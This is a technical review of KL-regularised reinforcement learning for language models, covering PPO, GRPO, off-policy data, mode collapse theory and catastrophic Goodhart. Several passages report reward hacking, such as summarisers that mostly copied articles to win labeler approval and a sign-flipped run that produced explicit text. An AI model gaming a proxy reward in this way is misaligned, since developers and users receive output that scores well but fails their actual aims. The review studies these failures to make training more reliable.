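# Stability of KL-regularised reinforcement learning from feedback in large language models

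## Reinforcement learning from feedback, the KL penalty, and the ways training fails

Reinforcement learning from feedback trains a language model on its own output. The model writes responses to prompts, some procedure scores them, and training updates the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually apply it after the model has learned to predict text from a large corpus, and often after it has learned to imitate example answers. They use it to make models follow instructions and, more recently, to make them better at mathematics and programming.

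Most versions subtract a penalty from the score when the model moves away from where it started. They measure that movement with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Developers use the penalty because the score rarely captures everything they want, and because the starting model has many abilities that the score doesn't measure. The penalty does not always keep training stable. Stability is harder to maintain under two common conditions, when the training data comes from an older or different version of the model and when a second network estimates how well each partial response will turn out.

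### From a prompt to an update

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy π, the text so far is the state, and the next token is the action. For a prompt x, the model samples tokens y_1, y_2 and so on until it stops. The probability of the whole response y is the product of the token probabilities. The reward R(x, y) normally comes once, at the end, for the whole response.

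The update has to spread a single reward over perhaps a thousand token choices. The basic method, the policy gradient, computes for each sampled token the change in the weights that would raise log π(y_t | s_t), where s_t is the prompt and all tokens before y_t. It multiplies this change by the advantage, which is how much better the token or response did than a baseline predicted, and averages over the batch. Tokens from better-than-expected responses become more likely and the rest less likely. Unless the method estimates the advantage separately for each token, it reinforces a bad step in a high-reward response as much as a good one.

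### Where the reward comes from

One source of reward is a model trained on human preferences. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked paid labelers to pick the best of four continuations of a text, then trained a network to predict the choice and used its output as the reward. The labels were noisy. Two labelers picked the same option 38% of the time on a task about positive sentiment and 46% of the time on summaries, compared with 25% by chance. Training therefore optimises a proxy reward, which estimates a judgement that people only partly share. The true reward is the quality the developers care about, which nobody in such a set-up observes directly.

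An AI judge is a language model that replaces human labelers. The reward models in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), for example, learned from choices that OpenAI's GPT-4 made between pairs of responses.

A verifier is a program that checks the answer. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) extract the final answer from a mathematical solution and give a reward of 1 if it matches the known result and 0 otherwise. This avoids the errors of a learned reward model, but bad reasoning that reaches the right answer still gets a reward of 1 because the verifier checks only the answer. Much of the recent evidence on stability comes from training with verifiers, and it may not carry over to learned reward models, whose errors can grow as the policy produces kinds of text that no labeler scored.

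### The penalised objective

Write π_ref for the reference policy, a frozen model that is usually the one training started from. Training then tries to maximise

E[R(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the average runs over prompts and over responses sampled from π, and the coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. The probability of a response is a product over tokens, so its logarithm is a sum, and the KL divergence splits the same way:

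KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[ Σ_t ( log π(y_t | s_t) − log π_ref(y_t | s_t) ) ]

The KL divergence can be estimated by sampling a response from the current policy and summing, over its tokens, the log-probability under the current policy minus the log-probability under the reference. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

If the policy has drifted by 0.01 nats per token, it gives its own tokens about 1% more probability than the reference does, on a geometric average. Over 1,000 tokens the drift adds up to 10 nats. At β = 0.01 the penalty is then 0.1, which is small compared with a verifier's maximum reward of 1. At the same drift per token, a response of 10,000 tokens would incur a penalty of 1.0, equal to the maximum reward. A KL figure is therefore hard to interpret without the length of the responses. Ziegler and colleagues also aimed for 10 nats on their sentiment task, but their continuations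 were 24 tokens long, so the drift was about 0.4 nats per token, roughly forty times the drift in this example.

Values of β are also hard to compare between papers because they depend on the scale of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues normalised their reward model to unit variance and used 0.03 and 0.1 for summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper on InstructGPT, reports that coefficients of 0 and 2 both gave poor human ratings and that the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02. Researchers often choose β roughly. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (OpenAI, 2021) used 0.02 for most runs, a value it describes as chosen in an ad hoc way to keep the KL in a range that seemed reasonable.

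The KL penalty is older than large language models. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, took it from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent earns reward but is penalised for deviating from a prior policy. They trained a small recurrent network to predict the next note in 30,000 songs, froze a copy as the prior, and tuned the network using hand-written rules of music theory as the reward. Their objective, E[r]/c − KL, is the modern objective, E[r] − β KL, divided by β, with c written for β. Tuning reduced the share of notes in excessively repeated passages from 63% to almost zero, and listeners rated the tuned network's melodies as more pleasing than those from the original network.

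Ziegler and colleagues applied the idea to GPT-2, a language model of 774 million parameters, with a reward learned from people. They used the penalty to preserve some randomness, to keep the policy in the region where the reward model's scores are meaningful, and, on the style tasks, to maintain the coherence that labelers had not been asked to judge. Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended with quite different KL divergences from the reference, so the researchers chose a target KL and adjusted β during training to reach it. After each step they computed the relative error (KL − target)/target, clipped it to between −0.2 and 0.2, and multiplied β by one plus a tenth of the result, so that β changed by at most 2% a step. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a KL penalty towards a reference policy was still the most popular form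 of regularisation in 2026.

### Two uses of KL

A second quantity in the same training loop is also called a KL penalty, and its coefficient is often also written β. It limits how far a single update may move the policy from the behaviour policy, which generated the current batch of data. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, tested such a penalty with its own adaptive coefficient, which doubles if the KL after an update is more than 1.5 times the target and halves if it is less than the target divided by 1.5. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) also writes the penalty as β times the KL to the old policy, a formula that could be mistaken for the objective above.

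The first penalty limits how far the policy moves in total, because the reference policy stays fixed, while the second limits how far it moves in each update, because the behaviour policy is replaced after every batch. A run can keep each of several thousand updates small and still end up very far from where it began, and a run held close to the reference policy can still take one abrupt step. Jaques and colleagues were aware that the two penalties differ little on paper. An earlier algorithm they built on, Ψ-learning, had used the policy from the previous iteration as its prior, and freezing that prior turned a rule for taking small steps into a rule for staying close to the data.

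Training loops for language models commonly contain both a penalty towards the reference and a speed limit, and the two interact in practice. Using a verifier as the reward, Shah and colleagues found that a small penalty (β = 0.005) could steady training on data from much older checkpoints, which is nominally the purpose of the speed limit.

### PPO and GRPO in outline

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is the algorithm that Schulman and colleagues introduced, and Ziegler and colleagues used it. It alternates between generating a batch and making several passes of updates over that batch. After the first update the policy no longer matches the one that produced the data, so PPO weights each token by the ratio

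w_t = π(y_t | s_t) / π_old(y_t | s_t)

where π_old is the policy at the start of the batch. This is an importance weight: it corrects for the fact that the current policy would have chosen the token more or less often. Left alone, the ratio invites very large updates. PPO therefore maximises the smaller of w_t × A_t and clip(w_t, 1−ε, 1+ε) × A_t, where A_t is the advantage and ε is typically 0.2. For a token with a positive advantage, the gain stops growing once its probability has risen by 20%. The clip removes the incentive to go further, which is weaker than forbidding it, and when a token has moved in the harmful direction the gradient that would bring it back stays in force.

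Schulman and colleagues compared clipping with KL penalties on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, the best adaptive KL penalty 0.74 and the best fixed one 0.72. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the average was −0.39, because training on one task left the policy far worse than random. Despite the differences in score, the two methods are closely related. Colletti and Holzinger (2026) prove in *KLip-PPO* that the gradient of the clipped objective is exactly that of a KL penalty whose coefficient varies from sample to sample. Their experiments are also on simulated robots.

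The advantage in PPO comes from a critic, a network trained alongside the policy to predict the reward still to come from a partial response. If the critic's value estimate is 0.3 and the response earns 1, the advantage is roughly 0.7. When the KL penalty is part of the reward, the critic has to learn the soft value, which is the expected reward minus the penalty still to come. A poor critic pushes the policy in the wrong directions, and a good one is hard to train. In *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) on Alibaba's Qwen team left critics out of their analysis, saying they found it "inherently difficult (if not impossible)" to build reliable value models in a general and scalable way.

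Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does not use a critic, which saves the memory and computation of a model typically as large as the policy itself. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the algorithm samples a group of responses to the same prompt, and the advantage of each is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, those two get about +1.7 and the other six about −0.6. If all eight are correct, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the rewards provide no learning signal for that prompt. The report's formula keeps both the clipped ratio to the old policy and a separate KL penalty, weighted by β, towards the reference. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the group average and the clipped loss are separable choices, which matters when working out which of them stabilised a run.

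### Where off-policy data come from

Off-policy data are responses that some policy other than the one now being updated has generated. In language-model training they have four main sources.

The most common source of off-policy data is reuse. Generating text is slow, so developers generate a large batch, split it into pieces and update the policy on each piece in turn. By the last piece, the policy has changed several times since it generated the text. Ziegler and colleagues made four passes over every batch, so even the early work was off-policy in this sense.

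In asynchronous generation, one set of machines generates responses continuously while another trains the model, so the responses always come from a somewhat outdated copy. Staleness is the number of updates between the checkpoint that wrote a response and the one being trained on it. Zheng and colleagues note that several successive versions of a model may each write part of a single long response. According to *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), asynchronous systems cap the staleness and weight each token by the ratio of its probability in training to the probability logged at generation.

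The source that is easiest to overlook is the software. Developers generate text with one program, built for speed, and compute gradients with another. *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies* (2026) gives the two separate symbols, π for the policy inside the training engine and μ for the policy inside the generation engine, because identical weights can yield different probabilities in each. The causes Zheng and colleagues list are mundane, such as different low-level routines for the same arithmetic. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a small selection of their parameters, make matters worse, since a tiny numerical difference can switch the selection. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) treats this training-inference mismatch as a possible cause of catastrophic collapse. It also means that a run which its operators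 describe as on-policy may be slightly off-policy from the first token. Zheng and colleagues separate the two effects by factoring the importance weight:

π(y_t | s_t) / μ_old(y_t | s_t) = [π_old(y_t | s_t) / μ_old(y_t | s_t)] × [π(y_t | s_t) / π_old(y_t | s_t)]

The first bracket is the mismatch between programs at the same weights, and the second is the effect of staleness. PPO's clip, as defined above, applies only to the second.

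Some methods learn from stored data. Jaques and colleagues used a replay memory of past sequences. Direct Preference Optimization, which Lambert describes, skips generation and trains on a fixed set of preferred and rejected responses. Its loss includes β and a reference policy.

Sampling fresh responses does not keep the reward model up to date. Ziegler and colleagues warned that if a reward model is trained on the original policy's text, its inputs shift substantially once the policy has changed. In the version with continuous labelling, they retrained their reward model 19 times during a run. This seemed to help with summaries, though they said part of the improvement may be noise, and it made no difference on the style tasks.

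### Four failures

Zheng and colleagues call training stable when performance improves steadily, on both the training reward and benchmarks, and the model's internal state does not shift abruptly. They track that state using the KL divergence between the training and generation engines and the policy's entropy, which measures how spread out its choices are. Runs can fail to meet this definition in several ways, which researchers do not always distinguish.

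| Failure | What happens | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Training collapse | Performance drops suddenly and does not recover | Reward and test scores fall together, often with exploding gradients |
| Uncontrolled drift | The policy keeps moving away from the reference in ways the reward never asked for | KL to the reference climbs without levelling off; fluency or old skills decay |
| Mode collapse | The policy concentrates on a few of the many good responses | Repeated samples for one prompt look alike and entropy falls, while average reward may look healthy |
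| Reward hacking | Proxy reward rises while true reward stalls or falls | Only a second measurement shows it, such as fresh human ratings |

Drift, mode collapse and reward hacking can occur together, as they did when Ziegler and colleagues removed the KL penalty from a run that optimised a sentiment classifier, used as a stand-in for human labels. Two samples they published for the same prompt contain the same string of gibberish ("These These These sound flowed instantly"). Replacing the penalty with a reward for entropy still produced gibberish.

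More often, one failure occurs without the others. Jaques and colleagues trained a control model on the music rules alone, with no KL penalty. As it learned the rules, the average log-probability of its notes under the frozen prior fell to −3.65. This corresponds to a probability of about 0.026, roughly that of picking any one of the 38 possible actions at random. Training had not crashed, but the model had lost what it had learned from real songs. How much this drift matters depends on what the model was meant to retain. Lambert reports work by Shenfeld and co-authors in which the KL from the starting model, measured on the new task's prompts, correlated closely with the loss of earlier skills (R² = 0.96). Although a correlation does not show that KL causes the loss, it makes KL a useful measure of forgetting even in training without a KL penalty.

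Training can collapse even when the reward is accurate. Shah and colleagues trained two models, with seven and eight billion parameters, on mathematics problems with an exact verifier, freshly generated data and a KL penalty. One way of estimating the penalty led to partial or complete collapse at every β they tried, from 0.05 to 1, while another trained smoothly. The gradient of the penalty caused the collapse. The policy was not exploiting an error in the verifier, because accuracy on held-out problems also fell.

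Reward hacking can happen in a run that looks healthy. The summarisers of Ziegler and colleagues trained without incident under a KL penalty, and labelers preferred their output to human-written summaries 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% on news articles. But the models were mostly copying. On news, 98% of their sentences came whole from the article, and labelers liked a baseline that repeats the first three sentences even better. Accuracy may explain some of the copying, since copying is the easiest way to be accurate and 29 of 30 news summaries made only supported claims, but it does not explain why labelers rated copied text above good human summaries. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that many labelers were checking for copying because that is quick. A bug in the same project provides a clearer example of reward hacking. It flipped the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty,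 so the model optimised for what labelers rated worst while the penalty kept its prose natural. The model wrote fluent, sexually explicit text whatever the prompt, and the team, who had been asleep during the run, discovered the problem when they woke up.

AI judges produce a milder version of this problem. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, lowering the KL penalty coefficient β caused large drops in overall performance with a 13-billion-parameter reward model, and smaller drops with a 70-billion-parameter one. Scores on the benchmark graded by GPT-4 fell less than overall performance, presumably because the reward models had been trained on GPT-4's choices. Tracking only that benchmark would have missed much of the decline.

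Mode collapse can occur even when the reward is correct and the optimiser works properly. A policy that always gives the same correct answer earns the same expected reward as one that spreads its probability over ten correct answers, so maximising expected reward creates no incentive to keep the other nine. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further and attributes the pressure towards collapse to the expected-return objective itself. On that account, a KL penalty counters this pressure without removing it, and β must be tuned carefully for the penalty to be strong enough.

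## Theory: the policy the penalised objective asks for, and why it can lack variety

The penalised objective has an exact solution. For a given prompt, the policy that maximises E[R] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) gives each response y the probability

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z, the sum of π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) over all possible responses, makes the probabilities add up to one. Perfect training would end at π* whatever algorithm it used. The formula therefore helps to separate two explanations for a model that keeps giving the same answer. Training may have gone wrong, or it may have reached a solution that has little variety in it.

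### Deriving the optimum

Fix a prompt and write the KL divergence as an average over responses sampled from π. The objective is then

J(π) = E[ R(y) − β log π(y) + β log π_ref(y) ]

Taking out a factor of −β gives

J(π) = −β E[ log π(y) − log π_ref(y) − R(y)/β ]

The last two terms are minus the logarithm of π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β), and by the definition of π* that product equals Z π*(y). Substituting it gives

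J(π) = −β KL(π ‖ π*) + β log Z

Z depends on the reference policy, the reward and β, but not on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so J reaches its maximum of β log Z exactly when π = π*.

Maximising the penalised reward is thus the same as minimising KL(π ‖ π*), the KL divergence from the policy π to the target π*. This is the reverse KL, which averages over the policy's own responses, whereas the forward KL, KL(π* ‖ π), averages over the target's responses.

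An earlier paper, *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction* (2016), gives the same exponential form for an objective that has an entropy bonus instead of the KL penalty and uses automatic scores, such as edit distance, as the reward. With the bonus set to zero, the optimal policy puts all its probability on a single output.

Suppose a verifier gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the reference policy solves a problem 20% of the time, the formula gives an optimal policy π* that solves it 40% of the time at β = 1 and 99.98% of the time at β = 0.1. As β falls towards zero, π* approaches the reference policy with the wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up.

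### How two responses compare

Z cancels when one divides the optimal probability of one response by that of another:

log [π*(y₁) / π*(y₂)] = log [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] + (R(y₁) − R(y₂)) / β

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue mainly from two special cases of this equation.

| β | Ratio when reference probabilities are equal and rewards differ by 0.1 | Ratio when rewards are equal and the reference ratio is 1,000 to 1 |
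|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | about 22,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.001 | e^100, or about 2.7 × 10^43 | 1,000 |

When two responses have equal reference probabilities, the ratio of their probabilities under π* grows exponentially with the gap in their rewards, so a small gap can make one much more likely than the other. This matters most for learned reward models, which rarely give two responses the same score. At the lower of the two β values that Ziegler and colleagues used for summaries, a summary that scores a tenth of a standard deviation higher than another is 28 times as likely, even if the two are equally good.

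When two answers have equal rewards, as any two correct answers do under a simple verifier, the ratio of their probabilities under the optimal policy doesn't depend on β. If the reference policy favours one correct solution over another by 1,000 to 1, so does the optimal policy, and weakening the penalty doesn't change that ratio.

When the higher-reward response is less likely under the reference policy, β determines which response dominates. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this on a toy distribution over 100 tokens with a hand-set reward. One peak had a reward of 0.75 and a log reference probability of −4.05, and the other had a reward of 1 and a log reference probability of −5.95. The equation gives a switch at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. In training, the policy's preference did switch between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

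### Mode collapse as the correct solution

GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that the objective often specifies mode collapse. They count a solution as varied if all high-reward responses have high probability, and argue that common settings rule this out. With a small β and varied rewards, the top-scoring response gets nearly all the probability. With equal rewards, the responses that the reference policy already favoured remain more probable. The published version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), adds that this happens "regardless of the policy optimization algorithm used".

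The argument is stronger when rewards vary, because the objective then creates a concentration that the reference policy did not have. When rewards are equal, the objective only preserves existing concentration, so a reference policy that spreads probability evenly over correct answers has an optimum that does the same. If a verifier-trained model ends up with much less variety among its correct answers than the model it started from, the formula for π* cannot fully explain the loss.

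The derivation suggests another part of the explanation. Since J(π) = −β KL(π ‖ π*) + β log Z, a policy π falls short of the optimum by β KL(π ‖ π*). Suppose π* divides its probability evenly between two methods of solving a problem, and a policy keeps one method and drops the other. The KL divergence is log 2, or 0.69 nats. At β = 0.001, dropping the method lowers the objective by about as much as losing 0.0007 of reward, or making seven extra mistakes in 10,000 problems. The varied policy has the higher objective, but the difference is so small that sampling noise can easily outweigh it.

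The KL penalty is much larger for a policy that repeats the same text word for word. If the reference policy gives each token of a 1,000-token response a probability of about 0.6, a policy that produces only that response has a KL divergence of about 500 nats, which lowers the objective by half a point of reward at the same β. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) uses this effect in a proof about training without labels, where the reward is agreement with the majority of the model's own answers. If collapsed reasoning departs from the reference at a fixed fraction of positions, its KL divergence grows at least in proportion to its length. The penalty therefore strongly discourages degenerate text, but a policy can settle on one method and still vary the wording with a KL divergence of less than one nat.

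### Full support does not mean variety

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) draw the opposite conclusion from the same formula in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*. They train a generator to write faulty reasoning steps and a reward model to catch them, with a KL penalty and an entropy bonus on both. In an appendix, they prove that if the reference policy has full support, meaning it gives every response a probability above zero, then so does the optimal policy, because an exponential is always positive. They infer that the generator "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution", and present this as a proof that the penalty prevents mode collapse.

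The lemma and the equation GX-Chen and colleagues use are both correct. They are compatible because a probability can be above zero and still be tiny. In the last row of the table, the lower-scoring response has a probability of roughly 4 × 10^−44. It is in the support of π*, but a computer drawing a billion samples a second since the Big Bang would almost certainly never have produced it. Juneja and colleagues themselves note that the optimum concentrates on the highest-reward actions as the coefficient approaches zero.

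Full support also does not distinguish penalised training from any other kind. A language model's softmax gives every token a positive probability, so even a badly collapsed model trained without a penalty has full support. The lemma does rule out a deterministic exact optimum, which plain reward maximisation allows. The experiments do not settle whether the KL penalty preserves variety. Removing the entropy bonus lowered average accuracy from 85.2% to 80.9%, but that test kept the KL penalty in place and did not measure variety.

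Adding an entropy bonus to the KL penalty flattens the optimal policy. GX-Chen and colleagues show that with a bonus of strength η, the optimal policy is proportional to π_ref(y)^(β/(β+η)) exp(R(y)/(β+η)). If η equals β, the exponent on π_ref is one half, and a reference ratio of 1,000 to 1 between answers with equal reward shrinks to about 32 to 1. The same flattening applies to every other output that is unlikely under the reference policy, including nonsense that the reward fails to penalise.

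### Changing the reward to get a varied optimum

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a more selective change, which they call Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). It works on a batch of sampled responses:

1. Choose a threshold τ above which a response counts as good.
2. Among the good responses, take the one with the highest reference probability as the anchor z.
3. Replace the reward of every good response y with R(z) + β(log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)), and leave the other rewards alone.

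Putting the new reward into the formula for π* cancels π_ref(y), so every good response gets the same weight, π_ref(z) exp(R(z)/β). At β = 0.01, a good response 1,000 times rarer than the anchor gets a reward bonus of only 0.07.

In the clearest test, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, to output either 1 or 2 at random, with a verifier giving a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Under an ordinary KL penalty, across several values of β and random seeds, all but one run ended up giving a single answer. With MARA, many runs produced the two numbers almost equally often and still learned the format.

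The ordinary runs collapsed further than the theory of the optimum predicts. The two answers, 1 and 2, earn the same reward, so π* keeps them in the reference policy's proportions. Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which the base model preferred. Any that settled on 2 reversed that preference, which π* never does when rewards are equal. MARA seems to have helped partly by correcting what happened during training, not only by changing the optimum.

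Evidence from a learned reward model is more limited. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended chat prompts and scored it with a second reward model not used in training. MARA scored 1.45 with reverse KL and 1.60 with forward KL, against 1.32 for GRPO, with standard errors of about 0.1. But there was little collapse to repair, since the number of functionally distinct answers was 4.01 for the base model and 3.96 after GRPO. MARA raised it to 4.14 with reverse KL, well within the error, and to 4.62 with forward KL. Neither version improved on GRPO in a measure of variety in meaning.

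On two drug-design tasks, where simulations score the molecules a model proposes, MARA increased the number of unique high-scoring molecules by 4% to 13%. Broader measures of those molecules' diversity stayed about the same.

MARA also has a drawback that barely shows in these tasks. The reference policy no longer affects the relative probability of responses that score above τ, so a strange one gets as much weight as a natural one. GX-Chen and colleagues describe the method as selectively reducing the KL penalty for high-reward samples. This is harmless only if those samples are in fact good.

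### Expected return as the cause

In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu look for the cause in the path of training instead of its end point. They consider a policy that picks one of several outcomes, with a separate adjustable score for each, and follows the exact gradient of expected reward. The log ratio of two outcomes then changes at the rate

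p₁A₁ − p₂A₂

where p is an outcome's current probability and A its advantage. An outcome that is already common gets a larger push, even if it is no better than its rival. Suppose two correct outcomes have probabilities 0.5 and 0.3, and wrong answers make up the remaining 0.2. The average reward is 0.8, so both correct outcomes have an advantage of 0.2. Their pushes are 0.10 and 0.06, and the gap between them widens.

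Sinha and colleagues call the resulting collapse inevitable, but the proof covers only expected reward, so this overstates what the equation implies for penalised training. A KL penalty adds a term to the gradient, and the combined objective is maximised by π*, not by a policy that produces a single outcome. The push towards collapse also weakens as the policy improves, because once wrong answers have almost disappeared, the advantages of the correct ones are close to zero and the ratio hardly changes. Still, the mechanism operates throughout the period when the policy is learning most, and when β is small the penalty does little to counter it.

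Their most useful experiment uses a grid with two equally rewarded end points, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. GRPO with an entropy bonus reached both early in training but later almost never reached the second. If the bonus applied to whole paths, the exact optimum would give every path equal probability and reach the second end point 17% of the time. This is further evidence that training can lose variety that the optimum retains.

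The proposed remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each outcome's reward by its current probability. The policy then stops changing when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. Two outcomes with rewards of 1 and 0.9 would have probabilities of 53% and 47%. With a KL penalty of β = 0.001 and a reference that gives both outcomes equal probability, the first would instead be e^100 times as likely as the second. The method estimates each probability by counting outcomes within a GRPO group. If five of eight responses give correct answer A, one gives correct answer B and two are wrong, each A response receives a reward of 1/(5/8) = 1.6 and the B response receives 1/(1/8) = 8, so the total reward for each answer is 8.

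Sinha and colleagues tested this on HypoSpace, a set of reasoning problems, each with a finite list of valid answers that a program can check. Both methods penalised KL divergence from the pretrained model. The figures are the shares of the valid answers that the trained model produced.

| Task | GRPO | With inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit experimental data | 16.0% | 43.9% |
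| 3D structures that fit a view from above | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Boolean programs that fit observations | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These gains are large but depend on tuning. The 43.9% is from the best of fifteen combinations of group size and scaling limit, and the worst reached 17.6%. Results on molecules are harder to interpret. On one of the drug-design tasks that GX-Chen and colleagues also used, the baseline algorithm found only one high-scoring molecule in 5,000 evaluations, whereas in their MARA experiments it found 100 in about 1,400 at the same threshold. The two teams evidently set up the baseline differently, so the sizes of their improvements are not comparable.

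A distribution proportional to reward is not always desirable either. If one outcome earns a reward of 1 and a hundred others earn 0.5 each, the best gets only about 2% of the probability. The method also needs a way to decide when two responses have reached the same outcome, which is easy for a final answer but hard for an essay. Sinha and colleagues add that the method does not directly apply to PPO with a learned critic, because its updates use value estimates rather than outcome counts.

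### Changing the divergence

Textbooks describe reverse KL as mode-seeking and forward KL as mass-covering. When a distribution is too simple to fit a target with two peaks, minimising reverse KL fits it to one peak, while minimising forward KL spreads it over both. Several groups have therefore replaced reverse KL with another divergence. DPH-RL, a method for training with verifiers, penalises distance from the starting model with forward KL or the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two.

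GX-Chen and colleagues show why a forward-KL penalty does not cure the problem by itself. The objective E[R] − β KL(π_ref ‖ π) has a different optimum, which is

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − R(y))

provided the reference policy covers some of the highest-reward responses. Λ is a constant larger than the maximum reward, chosen to make the probabilities add up to one. Two responses with equal rewards again keep their reference ratio at every β. The same is true of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, because at the optimum π(y)/π_ref(y) depends on the reward alone.

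For unequal rewards, the forward-KL optimum is less extreme but still strongly favours the response with the higher reward. With two responses that the reference policy considers equally likely, rewards of 1 and 0.9, and β = 0.001, the ratio is about 200 to 1, compared with e^100 to 1 under reverse KL. Forward KL also penalises the near-loss of a solution more heavily. If one of two equally likely correct answers falls to a probability of one in a million, the forward KL is 6.2 nats and the reverse KL is 0.69. At β = 0.001, however, even 6.2 nats is equivalent to losing only 0.006 of reward. On the task of choosing between 1 and 2, MARA produced more variety than the unmodified reward under either KL penalty.

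Using forward KL as a penalty is different from minimising the forward KL to a target policy. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that the gradient of the forward-KL-penalised objective is not, in general, the gradient of a forward KL to any fixed target. Minimising KL(π* ‖ π) would mean sampling responses from π* and training the model to imitate them. Nobody can sample from π* directly, but generating many responses and training on the best ones approximates this.

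Supporters of this approach attribute mode collapse to the use of reverse KL. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, argue that reinforcement learning implicitly minimises the reverse KL to a target distribution and concentrates on some of the target's high-probability regions at the expense of others. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) explains collapse in GRPO similarly and proposes Distribution-Matching Policy Optimization (DMPO), which approximates forward KL by constructing a target distribution over each group of sampled responses.

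A model flexible enough to represent π* exactly has the same optimum under both directions. The direction can therefore matter only when the model cannot fit the target or when training stops short of it. Real training always stops short, so this diagnosis is compatible with the one by GX-Chen and colleagues. However, changing direction would not add variety to a target that lacks it.

If developers know the distribution of answers they want, they can specify it directly. *MaD-RL* (2026) derives rewards from the gap between a known target and the frequencies of sampled answers, measured by forward KL, reverse KL or the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Forward KL becomes infinite when the policy gives no probability to an answer in the target, and reverse KL when the policy produces an answer outside the target. When a target is sharply peaked, the reverse-KL experiments therefore add a little probability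 to every answer. DMPO has no known target, so it builds one from a group of samples, which can include only solutions that the policy has already found.

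## Theory: what the penalty guarantees when the reward is wrong

The proxy reward is U = V + X, where V is a response's true reward and X is the error. Whether the KL penalty protects V while training maximises U depends largely on how often the reference policy produces a response with an extremely large error.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved the central results in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). Their theorems hold regardless of where the reward comes from, but the most worrying ones require an unbounded reward, an assumption that fits learned reward models better than verifiers.

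### Heavy and light tails

The error X on responses sampled from the reference policy is heavy-tailed if P(X > t), the chance that it exceeds a threshold t, falls more slowly than any exponential. This means that e^(at) P(X > t) grows without limit for every a > 0. Otherwise the error is light-tailed. A normal distribution has a light tail, and a power law such as P(X > t) = t^−2, for t above 1, has a heavy one.

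Suppose the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy and has a finite mean. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any target, however high, and any KL budget, however small, some policy reaches the target within the budget. The proof constructs one. It takes all the responses that score above t and multiplies their probabilities by a common factor, so that together they make up a share c/t of the output. Each of them scores more than t, so the average rises by at least about c. The KL cost is at most about

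(c/t) × log(1 / P(U > t))

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so raising t drives the cost towards zero while the gain remains.

The table works this out for the power law t^−2 and, for comparison, for the exponential tail e^−t.

| Tail | Threshold t | Chance of exceeding t under the reference | Chance under the new policy | Gain in average reward | KL cost in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
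| t^−2 | 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 0.01 |
| t^−2 | 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 20 | 0.00015 |
| e^−t | 10,000 | e^−10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| e^−t | 1,000,000 | e^−1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 10 |

Under the power law, responses that score above t average 2t, so the gain is 20. The higher threshold gives the same gain with about a seventieth of the KL. Under the exponential tail, the higher threshold does not reduce the KL.

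None of this gain has to be true reward. In the first row, the policy behaves like the reference 999 times in 1,000, and the remaining response's enormous score can come entirely from error. If the true reward is light-tailed, its average under the policy approaches a value no higher than the reference policy's as the KL goes to zero. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

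The argument carries over from scores to language models because only one sequence of tokens leads to each text, and the reward depends only on the finished text. If the factor multiplying a text's probability depends only on the text's score, the KL between the two policies is no larger than the KL between their distributions of scores.

### When a weaker penalty helps

With a light tail, a small KL divergence allows only a small rise in the average. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if V and X are light-tailed and independent, and V has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's average true reward rises without limit as β falls to zero.

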